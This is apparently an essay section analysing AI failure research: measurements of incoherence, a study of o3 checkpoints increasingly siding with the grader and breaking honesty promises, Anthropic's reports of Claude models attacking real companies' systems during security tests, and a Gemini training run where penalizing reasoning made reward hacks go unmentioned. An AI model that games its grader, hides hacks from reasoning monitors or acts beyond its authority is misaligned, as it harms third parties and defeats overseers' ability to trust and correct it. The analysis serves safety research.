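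A simple way to reduce scattered errors is to average several answers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. If a model's error split like Model B's, averaging ten answers would reduce the variance from 0.1875 to about 0.019 and the incoherence from 75% to 23%. Like the backup pump, averaging helps only against independent failures. It is also often impractical for a model that acts in the world, because the first attempt may be impossible to undo before the second.

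Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

### Industrial accidents are often consistent

A system safety engineer might not consider the poetry reader a typical industrial accident. The computer at the chemical reactor in England froze the controls because its programmers had designed it to, and it would have done the same every time that alarm arrived. In 30 reruns of the accident under identical conditions, the computer's incoherence would have been 0. The software on the Mars Polar Lander would likewise have shut off the engines whenever it received that signal from the legs.

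The scatter that Hägele and colleagues measure is closer to the random component failures that reliability engineers study and treat with redundancy. Many of the accidents Leveson describes would count as bias, as would wrong goals. A low score therefore cannot show whether a machine has a bad goal or a bad rule. The experiments also had no operators, managers or customers, so they could not test how much organizations contribute to failures.

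Another problem is that the tasks measure how well a model answers questions and fixes programs, not what it is trying to achieve. A paperclip maximizer would presumably make scattered mistakes in graduate chemistry too. An agent with a steady goal may also vary its methods, like a burglar who tries a different window every night, and can look incoherent to someone who records only the methods.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they need a well-defined target and so can't say much about open-ended or hidden goals. They also divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what its developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that it will come to dominate where developers specify the objective badly, because greater capability shrinks the other errors but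 not this one. Wiener had the same worry about the purpose put into the machine. The paper's results count mainly against a different possibility, that a model will acquire a goal unrelated to its training and pursue it consistently.

The measure also combines very different failures. A guess, a lapse of attention and a change of mind all add to variance. It depends on how often a model fails, too. For a single test that a model fails with probability q, and using the squared-error version from the example:

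incoherence = q(1 − q) / q = 1 − q

A model that fails the test 90% of the time scores 10%, and one that fails it 10% of the time scores 90%, even if both make the same kind of mistake. This difference can't easily explain the main finding, since the long and short answers were about equally accurate, but it is a good reason to be careful when comparing a strong model with a weak one.

Even a real loss of coherence might not make AI less able to achieve its goals. Google is surely less well coordinated than when it had ten employees, but it is much more powerful. Hägele and colleagues also tested models from summer 2025, and developers have strong commercial reasons to build models that can work steadily on long tasks.

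### Preferences that fit together

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) looked for something like goals in language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes and checking whether a single utility function could account for the choices. Such a function fitted the choices of larger models better. This is roughly what one would expect from the coherence argument, but it does not confirm the argument's explanation, since nobody was exploiting the smaller models' inconsistencies. Larger models may simply have learned people's preferences more precisely.

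Asking a model to pick one of two options also makes it hard to detect the preferential gaps that Thornley described, because a model with no preference still has to answer. A model's choices in a questionnaire also don't necessarily guide its actions. This result is compatible with that of Hägele and colleagues, just as a person can have firm views on which charities deserve money and still make erratic mistakes on a tax return.

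### Siding with the grader

Stronger evidence of goal-like behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model might learn to do what its developers want or what the grader rewards, and as long as the two coincide, it will behave the same way in either case. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI safety organization Apollo Research and at OpenAI, presents a way to tell which of the two a model has learned.

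They changed what the model believed about its grader. Their method has four steps:

1. Invent a world in which the grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer the opposite style. The styles are harmless alternatives, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. Use a language model to write thousands of documents from that world, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, and train a copy of the model under study on them.
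3. Train a second copy on documents from a world in which the grader and the users have swapped preferences.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use each style.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (rate of a style when the grader wants it and users don't) − (rate when users want it and the grader doesn't)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues converted the rates to log-odds, a scale that spreads out rates near 0% and 100%. They needed the grader's and users' preferences to conflict because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume users liked it too. They also left descriptions of how AI models behave out of the documents so that the copies could not simply imitate them.

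To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the balance between the two parties changed comparatively little.

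In a more serious test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while the leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
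| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two columns together show that much of the late version's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward. Someone who saw only the results for a grader that rewards honesty would conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy, since its rate of broken promises fell from 24% to 9%. Bostrom raised a similar difficulty about tests.

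Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen its tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues also measured versions of gpt-oss-120b that other people had trained to cheat on programming tests. These versions shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results do not show how a released model behaves, because the o3 versions were intermediate ones without safety training. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the promise test compares one early version with one late one, with about 300 attempts per condition. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, probably because they drew its attention to honesty in general. Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that some other feature of the documents favoured one party. They describe reward-seeking only as a property of a model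 in a particular kind of setting.

Within those settings, though, the model's behaviour fits the decision theorist's picture quite well, because the model changes its action when its belief about what earns reward changes. Hägele and colleagues would not have detected this, because they chose tasks in which the graded answer and the wanted answer were the same. But the model's preference for the grader's approval appeared during programming tasks, and nothing in the experiment shows it protecting itself from shutdown or gathering resources, as the chess robot would.

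Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models as trying to appear successful across many kinds of task, with much of the behaviour coming from a mix of motives rather than one goal. This looser description would explain why models can look purposeful in one setting and erratic in the next, but it is harder to test because a mix of motives is compatible with many results.

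### Security tests on the real internet

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three of them in July, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added the fourth in September. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise gave the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a piece of secret information to find there. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, it did.

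Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault. They interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm, which it calls recklessness.

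The models went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 met strong evidence that it was on the real internet and carried on. Anthropic's researchers reran it from points in the middle of the record, after editing the evidence to make the reality clearer. It admitted more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. When it later realized its mistake, it stopped at once. In most reruns, however, it continued the attack.
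- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it. It attacked that company in four separate runs. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon the task and found no way to do so. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the others.

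The evidence does not fit either extreme. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so these models could pursue an aim for a long time without losing track of it. But Anthropic chose these runs because they ended in break-ins, so they don't show how often models lose track of their aim in long runs. The research model's reruns do look inconsistent, since from the same starting point it sometimes stopped and more often attacked. Opus 4.7 was consistent, but the error it repeated was a false assumption about permission.

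Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. In the agent theorists' terms, this resembles goal misspecification more than a treacherous turn. The instructions specified what to find but not which systems were off limits. Weld and Etzioni's file-deleting softbot from 1994 had the same gap in its instructions, but the Claude models had evidence about the missing limit and tended to explain it away.

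A safety engineer would notice how many things went wrong around the models. Nobody had verified that the exercises were cut off from the internet. The models ran without the safeguards that come with the released versions, as is usual in such tests. Anthropic's staff had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting clues about whether it was real. The company didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August, because its first search covered about 141,000 records but missed a set of others. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found no further cases of similar severity.

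Anthropic later tested its monitors and found a more troubling failure of feedback. One kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event to look for sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Relying on a model's own account of its actions can lead a monitor into the same errors. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

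The engineer's remedies are to isolate the test environment, check the isolation independently, write down which systems are in scope, and give the model a way to stop. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It has set requirements for outside partners and agreed to let METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigate with access to staff and records. This is much closer to how aviation learns from accidents than anything in the early plans for Friendly AI.

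But isolation alone can't prevent these failures. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of a supposedly isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions. Someone who approaches the problem through agent design would therefore change the training so that the model weighs evidence honestly and stops when it is unsure of its authority. Anthropic found that more training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

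It is less clear how far the training has solved the problem. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The formula for a single test would put incoherence at about 20% for the older model and 70% for the newer ones, which shows how little one can learn from that number about the nature of the fault. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. Anthropic is therefore unsure how well the result predicts what they would do on the real internet.

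### A penalty on the model's reasoning

In the second case the organization's mistake changed the model itself. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. At Google, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts applied by accident to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of the run:

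- words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent
- features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent
- the share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have seen what looked like a great improvement.

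Suppose, for example, that an honest attempt earns 6 points on average, a hack earns 10, and the penalty for writing about a hack is 5.

- Honest attempt: 6
- Hack that the model writes about: 10 − 5 = 5
- Hack that the model does not mention: 10

Under the penalty, honesty scores better than open hacking, but silent hacking scores better than both. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so it can produce silent hacking without any plan to deceive, as happened with Ofria's digital organisms. Reward-seeking would probably make the change easier, since a model that reasons about its grader relies less on trial and error to find the loophole.

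Google's evidence comes from one small run, not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate, so the penalty is a likely cause of the model's silence about them in the other run. OpenAI had already warned that training a model's reasoning to meet particular criteria can lead it to hide its intent, and had advised other developers against strong training of this kind.

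An agent theorist would call this a wrong objective, since the training in effect rewarded the appearance of not hacking. The remedy would be to leave the reasoning alone and fix the grading so that hacks no longer score higher than honest work. A system safety engineer would be more likely to think of the relief valve whose indicator lights showed only that power had reached it. The developers used the written reasoning as an indicator of whether the model was hacking, and the training run made that indicator less reliable. The engineer would have someone check what each grader can read before a run begins, and would keep a second measure that the training cannot affect. Google's researchers could discover the problem because they had such a measure, based on features of the solutions themselves.
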